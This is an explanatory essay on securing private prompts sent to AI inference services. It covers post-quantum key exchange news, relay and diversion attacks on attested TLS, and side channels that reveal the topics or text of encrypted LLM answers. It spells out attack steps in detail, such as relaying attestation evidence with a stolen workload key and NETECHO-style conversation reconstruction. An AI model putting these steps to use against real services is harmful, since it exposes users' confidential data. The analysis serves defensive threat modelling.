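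Key exchange has long relied on elliptic curves, mainly X25519 and P-256, which a large quantum computer would break. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published replacements based on lattices (grids of points in many dimensions), including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. In November and December 2026, there was news of two batches of AI-discovered weaknesses in cryptography, one published and one secret. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people were conflating the two.

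The published batch concerns lattices. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers, whose main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, the family to which ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time for a lattice made of *k* components of size *n* is roughly

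*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows far more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had believed possible. But the NIST standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising *k*. Against even the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, on assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and they are already far out of reach.

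CIRG nevertheless thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, and advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the findings lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which are less efficient.

The undisclosed flaws probably matter more to a service running today. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic schemes that internet traffic relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, a software patch won't fix them. The companies said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm, but they are moving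 up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

NIST (2026) had already said on 3 December that it remained confident in the post-quantum standards. Soghoian observed that this seemed to refer only to the published work. The companies' statement also covers unpublished work, but outsiders cannot verify it.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to identify the attack's target from guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. The NSA told operators to look for any elliptic curve other than P-384 or P-521, such as P-256 or X25519, but accepted RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The attack presumably runs on ordinary computers, since nobody had announced a leap in quantum hardware.

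Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so its list might look the same without any new attack. This is a good reason not to read much into the list, but there is other evidence. Soghoian relays a report from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which differs from the everyday one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that attacks by ordinary computers on at least one widely used public-key system have advanced substantially. Mozilla doesn't know the details either, but its engineers assume that well-resourced states may now be able to break such a system. That would be consistent with the US agencies' assurance that there is no "immediate and widespread" threat.

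A threat model doesn't need to settle whether Valsorda or Hurst is right, because a claim of ten years' secrecy that rests on X25519 or P-256 alone is now hard to defend either way. Quantum computers had already made it doubtful. The usual replacement is a hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, which performs both an X25519 and an ML-KEM-768 exchange and mixes the two secrets, so an attacker has to break both. Going by the companies' statement, the secret findings can affect only the X25519 half, and the published ones concern the ML-KEM half. That makes the hybrid a safer choice than either scheme alone. Valsorda notes that even the NSA, which used to recommend against hybrids, now permits this one. Hybrid exchanges exist only for TLS 1.3, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains, so an internal link that still runs TLS 1.2 can't use them.

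In Oblivious HTTP, the relay removes the outer TLS layer and holds the inner ciphertext, so post-quantum TLS does not stop a relay from keeping a copy and decrypting it later with a quantum computer. The inner encryption has to be post-quantum as well.

Post-quantum signatures are further behind than post-quantum key exchange. According to Mozilla, no publicly trusted authority yet issues post-quantum certificates. An attacker who could forge a certificate's signature and intercept the connection could pose as the edge proxy and complete a valid hybrid key exchange with the lawyer's browser. The threat model therefore needs a separate assumption about signatures. Attestation needs one too, because Intel's evidence has relied on P-256 signatures, and an attacker who could break those could forge evidence without physically opening a server.

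### Recorded traffic

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this threat. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years until the migration to stronger encryption is complete, and *z* the years until someone can break the present encryption. Secrecy fails if

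*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose the contract must stay secret for 10 years and the operator needs 3 years to migrate. The operator sends the last prompt under the old encryption at the end of year 3, and it must stay secret until the end of year 13. A break at time *z* exposes a prompt sent at time *t* too soon if *z* < *t* + 10. A break at the end of year 11 is therefore too soon for everything sent after year 1, which is two-thirds of the traffic during the migration if usage is steady. A break at the end of year 9 is too soon for all of it.

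Slow migration makes the test harder to pass. The US government's deadline for moving its most important systems to post-quantum key exchange is the end of 2030, about four years away, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. If data must stay secret for the same 10 years, the old encryption would have to last 14. An operator that finishes by mid-2027 needs it to last about 10.5 years, but no operator can get below 10, because migration doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. If a few governments can break P-256 today, *z* is zero for them, and they can read every recorded conversation that relied on it. The operator can then only limit how much more they collect.

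Nobody can calculate *z*, and estimates of it keep changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a November paper that made a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. An operator can't safely rely on an official timetable either, since NIST has promised a faster one without giving dates. The threat model has to state its own assumption about *z* and date it, so that readers know which findings the assumption reflects.

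The test also applies to each link separately. Mozilla reports that 52% of the TLS connections Firefox starts already have post-quantum protection, and blames the rest on servers that don't support it. That figure covers only the connection from the browser to the first machine that decrypts. An edge proxy could accept X25519MLKEM768 from the lawyer and forward the contract to a gateway in another city under X25519 alone. The lawyer can inspect the first connection in some browsers, but needs the operator or an auditor to vouch for the others. A statement that covers the whole path might read:

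> "As of 5 December 2026, every network link that carries prompts, from the customer's browser to the decode machine, sets up its keys with both X25519 and ML-KEM-768. We assume that nobody who records this traffic will break both schemes within 10 years of the customer sending the prompt. We claim no lasting secrecy for earlier prompts protected by X25519 or P-256 alone."

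## Which machine attestation identifies

A promise to encrypt every link is useful only if the customer knows which machine is at the other end. The customer can identify a machine by its name or by the software it runs, but the machine with the expected name may not be the one running the expected software. An attacker who can separate the two can let one machine pass the customer's checks while another receives the contract.

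### Names, machines, software and callers

At least five identities matter when the lawyer sends a contract.

| Identity | Usual proof | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Certificate from a certificate authority (CA) | Which machine and software are behind the name |
| Physical machine | Chip identifier backed by the hardware maker's keys | What the machine runs and who guards it |
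| Running software | Measurement (hashes) in attestation evidence | Which of many identical machines runs it |
| Calling service | Workload credential, such as the gateway's | Which customer the service is acting for |
| Customer | API key or login | Whether the rightful customer is using it |

In *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2025) compare the first and third kinds of proof. With ‖ for "followed by", they are

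certificate = sign(CA's key; server name ‖ server's public key)

evidence = sign(attestation key; measurement ‖ public key from the TEE).

A certificate authority vouches for the server's certificate, and the chip maker vouches for the attestation key. The attestation evidence contains no server name, and machines running the same image produce the same measurement. A threat model that includes the step "the client verifies the server" should therefore specify whether the client checks the certificate or the attestation evidence.

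Programs inside the operator's network also have to identify one another. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each program (a *workload*), such as the gateway, a name and a short-lived credential to prove it. Software on each host issues the credential after checking facts such as which account the program runs under, so an administrator who controls the host can usually obtain the credential too. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing ways to use such identities across systems. By 2025 its drafts covered both TLS and attestation, but Sardar and colleagues noted that combining them was still an open problem.

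The harm from a stolen credential depends on which one it is. With the law firm's API key, a thief can send requests at the firm's expense and read any stored conversations that the key unlocks. If the service separates caches by account, the thief's requests also use the firm's part of the cache. The key does not decrypt the lawyer's traffic. With the gateway's credential, a thief who can reach the internal network can submit requests to the engine on behalf of any customer. The engine's credential is more dangerous, because a thief who can also redirect internal traffic can pose as the engine and receive prompts. Short lifetimes help in every case, because a thief who cannot renew a one-hour credential can use it for at most an hour, while an API key may work for years.

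### Replay, diversion and relay

The lawyer cannot learn from any of these credentials whether the model runs in isolated hardware. Attested TLS is meant to show that, and its protocols differ in when the server produces the evidence. Intel's RA-TLS produces it before the handshake and puts it in the certificate. Other protocols produce it during the handshake (*early* or *intra-handshake* attestation) or afterwards. In each case, software in the TEE gives the hardware a short value, which the hardware signs along with the measurement but does not interpret. Much of the protocol's security depends on what that value is.

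Two private keys are easy to confuse here. Software in the TEE normally generates the *workload key* and uses it to sign the TLS handshake. The *attestation key* belongs to the hardware and signs the evidence. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, defines three attacks by what the attacker needs:

- **Replay.** The attacker presents old evidence that no longer describes the machine's state. This needs only a copy of the old evidence.
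- **Diversion.** The attacker redirects a connection to a machine whose attestation key it has. This needs control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world.
- **Relay.** The attacker passes the client's request to a genuine machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. This needs whatever the protocol uses to tie the evidence to the connection.

A fresh nonce from the client stops replay but not diversion. Suppose the lawyer's software expects a certain program on machine 1, and an attacker has extracted machine 2's attestation key.

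1. The attacker redirects the lawyer's connection to machine 2.
2. Machine 2 signs evidence that combines the expected program's measurement with a public key of the attacker's choosing.
3. The lawyer's software finds a valid signature, because the chip maker vouches for both machines, and a correct measurement.
4. It sends the contract, which the attacker reads.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) found that in RA-TLS and an early IETF draft, the client accepts a connection without checking which machine it has reached. Both send attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so the client never verifies the server's name. One compromised TEE anywhere could then undermine every such connection. If a million machines each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing their key in a given year, the chance of at least one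 loss that year would be about 63%.

### Three keys and a correspondence property

To prevent relay, the evidence has to refer to the connection that carries the prompt. In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client sends a value *g*^*x* in its first message (ClientHello) and the server replies with *g*^*y* (in ServerHello). Both sides then compute *g*^*xy*, which an eavesdropper cannot compute, and derive the connection's keys from it. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), accepted at the ESORICS conference, distinguishes three levels at which a protocol can tie evidence to a connection.

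| Level | Key | Derived from | What the key protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret | *g*^*x* and *g*^*y* | Nothing directly; it is the source of the other keys |
| 2 | Client's handshake key | Shared secret, ClientHello and ServerHello | The client's last handshake message |
| 3 | Client's application key | Shared secret and all messages up to the server's Finished | The prompt |

The security goal is a correspondence property: whenever a client accepts evidence for a key, the attested machine holds that key. In symbols, for all evidence *ev* and keys *k*,

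ClientAccepts(*ev*, *k*) ⇒ MachineHolds(*ev*, *k*).

Sardar and colleagues check a slightly different formula:

ClientAccepts(*ev*, *k*) ∧ MachineHolds(*ev*, *k*′) ⇒ *k* = *k*′.

A relay violates this formula because the same evidence appears in two connections with different keys, one between the lawyer and the attacker and the other between the attacker and the genuine machine. But the formula holds trivially for forged evidence, because no genuine machine produced it, so there is no *k*′ to compare. Diversion therefore needs a separate analysis.

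Level 3 implies level 2, and level 2 implies level 1. Barring hash collisions, two connections can have the same application key only if they have the same shared secret and the same messages. A protocol that fails at level 1 therefore fails at all three.

### Seven ways to bind evidence

Sardar and colleagues tested seven choices for the value that the hardware signs, using ProVerif, which either proves a property against a Dolev–Yao adversary or looks for an attack. The users listed in this table come from their slides and a later draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

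| Value in the evidence | Systems named as using it |
|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, earlier specification |
| 2. Client's attestation nonce | None |
| 3. Early exporter (a value derived from ClientHello) | None |
| 4. Server's public key | None |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 | None |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
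| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | An earlier IETF draft |

Sardar (2026) reports in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that none of the seven prevented relay, even at level 1.

The client's nonces are the easiest to defeat. Without stealing a key, the attacker can copy the lawyer's nonce into its own connection to a genuine machine, receive fresh evidence containing the nonce, and pass that evidence on to the lawyer. The early exporter depends only on the client's first message, so it contains nothing that distinguishes one server from another.

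Including the server's public key is better because the attacker then needs the matching private key, called the workload key, to relay evidence. An attacker with a stolen copy of that key can do so as follows.

1. It intercepts the lawyer's connection and obtains evidence from the genuine machine that covers the lawyer's nonce and the machine's public key.
2. It answers the lawyer with a *g*^*y* of its own, the genuine evidence, and a handshake signature made with the stolen key.
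3. The lawyer's software accepts, and the attacker can compute the key that encrypts the prompt.

The attacker can then forward the contract to the genuine service and return the genuine answer, so the lawyer notices nothing.

Early attestation also has a timing problem, because the server sends its evidence before its Finished message, when the application key does not exist yet. Sardar and colleagues conclude that early attestation can reach at most level 2. Their proposed repair, which changes the evidence and the server's handshake signature, reaches that level. But the level 2 key encrypts only a handshake message, and the client has not yet authenticated the server when the two sides derive it.

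The models cover handshakes in which only the server authenticates and no pre-shared key is used. They also assume the diversion flaw is already fixed, which isolates the relay problem.

### Disclosure and the reviews that came before

The resulting vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, concerns Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on AMD and Intel hardware and gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no known exploitation in March. Cocos AI acknowledged the findings in a technical post.

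Sardar and colleagues first reported the vulnerability to the vendor on 7 October 2025 and informed the IETF on 11 January 2026. Cocos AI published an advisory on 23 March, and the CVE followed on 26 March, 170 days after the first report. In July, the Consortium's prototype was archived and the original IETF draft was withdrawn. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July. Another vendor, Privasys, published several in early September and switched two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation.

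In September, the same draft listed Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable. Meta's entry may be out of date, because the white paper describing its system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), reached its third version on 20 October 2026.

The draft counts 14 published advisories and CVEs against early attestation, but three of them describe the same Cocos AI flaw. The most severe of the 14 concerns Contrast policies that fail to detect some substituted software images. Another concerns Cocos AI software that accepts evidence with the signed value missing. These are serious faults in products that use early attestation, but they are not evidence that every early protocol must fail.

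Meta commissioned outside reviews before the relay attack became public. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure critical data and never to trust unmeasured data. That advice helps establish what runs on a machine, but a relay attack exploits uncertainty about which machine the client has reached. Trail of Bits missed the attack, and one of its researchers confirmed to Sardar that the review did not use formal methods. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on a second review, whose scope listed RA-TLS as a means of server authentication. The AsiaCCS study disputes that RA-TLS provides this. Anyone reviewing such a system should therefore ask which protocol attacks its audits looked for.

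### Should the attacker have a leaked key?

Most deployed designs in the table include the server's public key, so the relay attack on them requires a stolen workload key and falls outside any threat model that excludes key theft.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, the successor to the withdrawn draft, do rule it out. They assume that the TEE generates the key and that the key never leaves it. Their evidence contains a value called a binder, computed as

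base = KDF(Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello))

binder = KDF(base, Hash(server's public key)),

where KDF is a standard key-derivation function. The two hello messages contain fresh random values from both sides, so neither side can force an old binder to recur. Sheffer and colleagues claim that this resists relay as well as binding to a secret from the finished handshake does. They also see practical advantages in early attestation: applications need no new code, and both identities are known as soon as the handshake ends. They acknowledge that the protocol alone guarantees only that the TEE knows the key, and that it still needs formal validation.

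Descriptions of the CVE also treat the leak as difficult. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, extracting the key requires physical access, or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack (one that exploits a processor's speculative work). One could add that an attacker who can read a private key from a TEE's memory can probably read the contract there too, so a threat model that assumes the leak seems to leave nothing to protect.

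Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can leak in other ways. An operator may supply the key from outside at runtime, the server's code may have a flaw that reveals it, or copies of a virtual machine may start with the same random state and generate the same keys. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, although this does not show that any attested TLS product was affected. The hardware would still sign evidence for a predictable key. A leak can also expose more than one prompt, because a thief who copies a long-lived key can impersonate the service until the operator replaces the key.

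Sardar argues that attestation adds little if it fails whenever the server's private key leaks, since the same leak lets a thief impersonate an ordinary TLS server. This overstates the case, because attestation would still stop an operator who never had the key from swapping in an engine that logs prompts. But the argument is a good reason for a threat model to assume the attacker can get the key when it is long-lived or comes from outside the TEE. If the TEE generates a new key for each connection, it is more reasonable to assume the key won't leak, provided the model states that assumption.

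The new binder is not among the seven choices in the table. Sardar and colleagues reject it because it contains no shared secret. That objection seems too strong if the whole TLS program runs inside the TEE and signs only binders from its own handshakes. A thief with the workload key would need the genuine machine to sign a handshake containing the thief's *g*^*y*, which it would not do. If the TLS program runs outside the TEE, the host can submit a binder from any handshake, and the stolen key is enough. That arrangement is unsuitable for private prompts anyway, because the host has the session keys. A machine-checked model of the binder would best settle the question.

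Attackers have extracted attestation keys from real hardware, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software-only attack that forged AMD's attestation reports. Sheffer and colleagues accept that attestation alone is vulnerable to impersonation, and recommend requiring an ordinary certificate as well. An outsider with a stolen attestation key would then also need the private key for the service's certificate. The operator already has the certificate's key, so if the operator is the adversary, the client also needs to know which physical machines are acceptable, for example from a list of chips like TEE Anchor's.

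Some vendors reject the idea that the findings discredit confidential computing, and object to coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), a vice president at the confidential computing company Anjuna, argues that the flaw lies in one way of constructing the protocol and that the research assumes sound hardware. The relay study does assume sound hardware, but the diversion study starts from a compromised attestation key.

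Van Lare proposes attesting each TEE first, releasing a shared secret only to those that pass, and using the secret to set up the connection. This removes the handshake's timing problem, but the secret still has to reach the right TEE, usually encrypted to a public key in its evidence. Someone who stole the matching private key could also obtain the secret, as could a machine using a stolen attestation key. Anjuna sells software built on this approach, and its safety also depends on both keys staying secret.

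The wording of product announcements can hide these assumptions. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) promises "strong assurance" that a connection ends inside the attested virtual machine, because the evidence contains the fingerprint of the machine's TLS certificate. The assurance holds only while the certificate's private key stays inside that machine.

### Attestation after the handshake

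In the alternative that Sardar favours, the client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake, with a certificate, before any attestation. The client then sends a nonce, and the server returns evidence that covers the nonce and the exported keying material, a value that both sides derive from the finished connection. The client compares this value with its own and sends the prompt only if they match. In a relay, the attacker has separate connections to the lawyer and to the genuine machine, so the evidence covers the value for the attacker's connection to the machine, which does not match the lawyer's.

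This works only if the attested software signs values from its own connections. A TEE that signs any value the host supplies could also produce valid evidence for the attacker's connection. The application also has to hold back the prompt until the check finishes, which loses some of the simplicity of early attestation. But a client that wants fresh evidence during a long connection needs attestation after the handshake anyway, which is why Sardar and colleagues consider early attestation unnecessary.

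As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on attestation after the handshake, but the formal proof was still in progress. The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, particularly for a design that has had less scrutiny than the one it would replace. Sardar co-wrote the leading draft for attestation after the handshake with some of the people who wrote the early-attestation draft. The IETF's SEAT group is choosing between the approaches. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter.

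### Two later designs

TLSLatch, from Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, assumes that the attacker may have the service's certificate key. Gu and colleagues define the attack by its outcome. The client accepts a false endpoint and sends a request, the attacker reads it, and the genuine service supplies the answer. They give two sets of resources that suffice:

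certificate key + a TEE that the client accepts and the attacker controls

certificate key + an ordinary computer + a copy of the secret that the evidence vouches for.

In many designs, the attestation evidence covers the certificate key itself, so a thief who has that key can impersonate the attested machine from an ordinary computer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute keeps the certificate key separate from the attested key, which its servers periodically replace. TLSLatch ties the evidence to the server's *y*, a secret that exists for only one connection.

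1. A program inside the confidential virtual machine watches for the server's *g*^*y* and records which local connection sent it.
2. The hardware signs evidence containing a hash of *g*^*y* and a label for the server's role.
3. A program on the client's computer lets the first handshake message through, then holds back everything else, including the prompt.
4. If the evidence matches the *g*^*y* that the client received, the program releases the held data and steps aside. Otherwise, it discards them.

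An attacker with the certificate key can send its own *g*^*y*, which the genuine machine will not endorse, or forward the genuine machine's *g*^*y* without knowing *y*. Gu and colleagues show that the attacker's chance of recovering a random ℓ-bit secret is at most 2^(−ℓ) plus a negligible amount. Since *g*^*y* is public, their result suggests that evidence need not contain a shared secret. However, trustworthy software must confirm where *g*^*y* came from, so the trusted computing base includes the watching program, the virtual machine's kernel and its TLS library.

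The proof excludes resumed connections and data sent before the handshake ends, and attestation evidence is never refreshed after a connection is accepted. The proof also does not cover an attacker who controls an accepted TEE, so a stolen attestation key remains dangerous. TLS has to end inside the virtual machine, so an operator that checks API keys at the gateway would need a workaround. A lower-overhead batch mode lets prompts go out before connections are verified, so it can detect a false endpoint but cannot stop the contract from reaching it.

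TLSLatch needs no changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificate. In tests with a server on Hygon processors, it completed 1-kilobyte requests 57 to 66% faster than TNG, an open-source gateway, when TNG wrapped the original TLS connection in an attested tunnel. The tests measured data transfers, not inference, where GPU time would make the difference less noticeable.

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect only part of a program, known as an enclave. Ordinary software outside the enclave calls it, and the enclave's evidence stays valid even if an attacker has replaced that caller. In an inference service, the caller might be a program that passes prompts to a protected engine, and a malicious version could alter the contract or copy the answer. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by adding a trusted background program that measures the caller's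 code while it runs. A security chip on the motherboard signs measurements of the software that the machine loaded at startup.

A second enclave, which serves the background program, encrypts the nonce with a processor-dependent key to stop a malicious caller from borrowing evidence from a healthy machine. The original enclave can derive the same key only if both enclaves are on the same machine. Sasaki and colleagues verified this design against replay, forgery and relay with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif. They modelled TLS as a secure channel, so the verification does not cover whether the evidence belongs to the lawyer's connection. They also assumed that the Linux kernel is trusted, although SGX normally leaves it outside the trusted computing base, so an operator who controls the kernel could defeat the check on the caller.

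## What an encrypted stream reveals

Even after the lawyer's software has confirmed that it reached the right machine and encrypted the contract to it, the answer crosses the network in pieces. Anyone on the path, such as someone on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government agency, can record the size and arrival time of each piece. In attested designs, the operator is another observer, because its gateway relays every encrypted piece and can measure it with almost no network noise. A customer who distrusts the operator therefore has more reason to worry about sizes and timing than one who trusts it.

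### From packet sizes to words

In modern TLS, a record that carries *n* bytes of plaintext takes up

*n* + *C*

bytes on the network, where *C* is a fixed overhead. A service that streams one token per record therefore reveals the length of every token. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows one of the company's own streams, in which a 95-byte packet carried the token "Port" and the next, of 93 bytes, carried "ug". The wrapping took up 91 bytes each time, so an observer who knows the format can subtract it from every later packet.

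Sending several tokens together makes the pattern of token lengths harder to read but doesn't remove it. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines an 804-byte packet from DeepSeek's API. Each token comes with about 264 bytes of wrapping, so the packet must hold three tokens totalling 12 characters. The lengths also depend on the tokeniser. DeepSeek's splits "severability", a common word in contracts, into pieces of 5 and 7 letters, while GPT's splits it into pieces of 2, 3 and 7.

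Many sentences can fit the same list of lengths. For example, "She has a ____ and a ____" could be missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which gives about 796,000 possible sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) narrowed the choice by training a language model to translate sequences of lengths into text. They trained it on several hundred thousand GPT-4 answers, from which it learned the assistant's stock openings, and gave it each recovered sentence as context for the next.

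The paper's headline figures, 29% of answers accurately reconstructed and 55% with their topic inferred, cover only the first sentence of each answer. Over whole answers, the attack closely reconstructed 5.5% and inferred the topic of 38%. The test for success was also loose, since a reconstruction counted if its similarity score with the original text exceeded 0.5. One sentence about alcohol's effect on liver function was reconstructed as a sentence about its effect on sleep, and still counted as a success with a score of 0.66. On real traffic, the attack inferred the topic of 38% of ChatGPT answers in the browser but only 17.7% of answers from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

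### Leaks that survive equal-length tokens

Padding every token to the same length would defeat this attack, but serving engines also release tokens unevenly. In *speculative decoding*, a small model or a lookup drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The engine sends the correct tokens together, so predictable passages arrive in bigger bursts.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, recorded these bursts for 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognise them. With the model's randomness set low, the classifier matched new answers to the correct question 78 to 100% of the time, depending on the drafting method. With more randomness, the weakest result dropped to 24%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on similar questions, without the exact list, recovered the patient's disease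 or symptoms only 20 to 40% of the time. Padding every token to the longest length left accuracy on the original 50 questions above 50%, because packet sizes still showed how many tokens had arrived together.

Packet timing alone can reveal what a conversation is about. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used packet arrival times to tell medical conversations from coding ones with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. Against ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish particular messages or infer the user's language. Network congestion disturbs packet timing far more than packet sizes.

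Operators can turn off speculative decoding, but they still have to generate tokens one after another, so longer answers take more time. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the total response time to estimate the number of tokens in the answer. In translation, for example, that number varies with the target language. Turning off streaming doesn't prevent this, because the observer still sees how long the single reply took and how large it was.

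### Picking out one topic

An eavesdropper may be able to identify the subject of an encrypted conversation without reading its words. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this in *Whisper Leak* by trying to pick out conversations on a single subject. They collected 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timing of the encrypted records, then tested them on 20 phrasings left out of training.

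Each classifier's score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and *recall* is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so 100% is a perfect score. Random guessing would score about 50%, because roughly half of the conversations concerned money laundering. The paper reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, although its table of results shows 13 at 98.0% or higher and 17 above 97%. Gemini models, which sent between 18 and 56 tokens at a time, scored 82 to 84%, and two of Amazon's models scored 71 and 78% for no obvious reason. The classifiers' performance came mostly from packet sizes, and timing alone averaged about 70%.

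These are strong results for one narrow topic. Random Quora questions are rarely about anything close to money laundering, so the test can't show whether the classifier would also flag a question about tax evasion, whose answer might begin similarly. The test also used only single questions, and McDonald and Bar Or expect long conversations to leak more.

### False alarms at scale

A test in which half of the conversations are on the target topic is a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a national network, where almost none are. Microsoft's blog post about the same research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes someone monitoring 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic. Under those conditions, the paper projects 100% precision at 5 to 20% recall for 17 models, meaning the attack would identify 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

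The projection depends on the false-positive rate *f*, the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. With recall *r* and *N* ordinary conversations for each target,

precision = *r* / (*r* + *Nf*).

At 20% recall and *N* = 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target conversation, the eavesdropper needs a false-positive rate of *f* = 0.2/10,000 = 0.002% for half of the flagged conversations to be real targets. That is one false alarm in 50,000 ordinary conversations. The experiment used fewer than 12,000 per model, too few to confirm a rate that low.

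If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* ordinary conversations, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. McDonald and Bar Or do not say how many ordinary questions they kept for testing, and their description of the split assigns all of them to training and validation. Their projections suggest that they tested on 2,343, a fifth of 11,716. For four models they give a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which matches a single false alarm among 2,343 questions, since 0.5/(0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 0.105.

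The table shows the lowest precision compatible with a flawless test at 20% recall.

| Ordinary conversations tested without error | Upper limit on *f* | Precision, 1 target per 10,000 ordinary | Precision, 1 target per 9 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,343 (probable test size) | 0.128% | 1.5% | 95% |
| 11,716 (every question collected) | 0.026% | 7% | 99% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 50% | 99.9% |

The data are consistent with an attack that raises about 65 false alarms for each correct one, and also with one that raises almost none. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading, and Microsoft warns that the volume and diversity of the test data limit the projections. The blog post nevertheless states that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people asking about such topics, which the test cannot establish.

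The last column matters more to the lawyer. A rival who already knows that the firm is working on one of ten kinds of deal has a much narrower search than someone monitoring a country's traffic, and at least 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Repeated conversations also help the eavesdropper. If errors in separate conversations are independent, two flags on the same person raise the worst-case precision at 1 in 10,000 from 1.5% to about 71%. Independence is doubtful, though, because someone whose ordinary questions resemble the target will set off false alarms repeatedly.

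### Recovering whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues went further and tried to recover both sides of a conversation. In their attack, NETECHO, the attacker uses the same application as the victim, sends it thousands of queries, and stores each conversation with its traffic pattern.

1. A classifier guesses the topic from the victim's traffic.
2. The attacker looks up stored conversations on that topic with the most similar traffic.
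3. A language model writes an answer that resembles those examples and fits the observed lengths, and a second model works back to a likely prompt.
4. The attacker sends the guessed prompts to the application, keeps any that produce traffic closer to the victim's, and repeats the process.

In tests on medical and legal prompts, NETECHO recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. The legal test closely resembles the lawyer's situation, because its ten topics were types of text found in legal documents, such as severability clauses. On encrypted traffic from DeepSeek's chatbot, the classifier in the first step picked the right topic for 93% of legal prompts and 98% of medical ones.

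Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The traffic always belonged to one of ten known topics. The prompts followed a common structure, so some of the recovered text was presumably boilerplate. A recovery counted as successful at 50% similarity, and the experimenters reconstructed some of the traffic patterns from the text of API replies instead of capturing every packet. If a lawyer pasted in an unfamiliar contract, the attack would probably give a good idea of the subject but recover the terms much less reliably.

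### Models and agents

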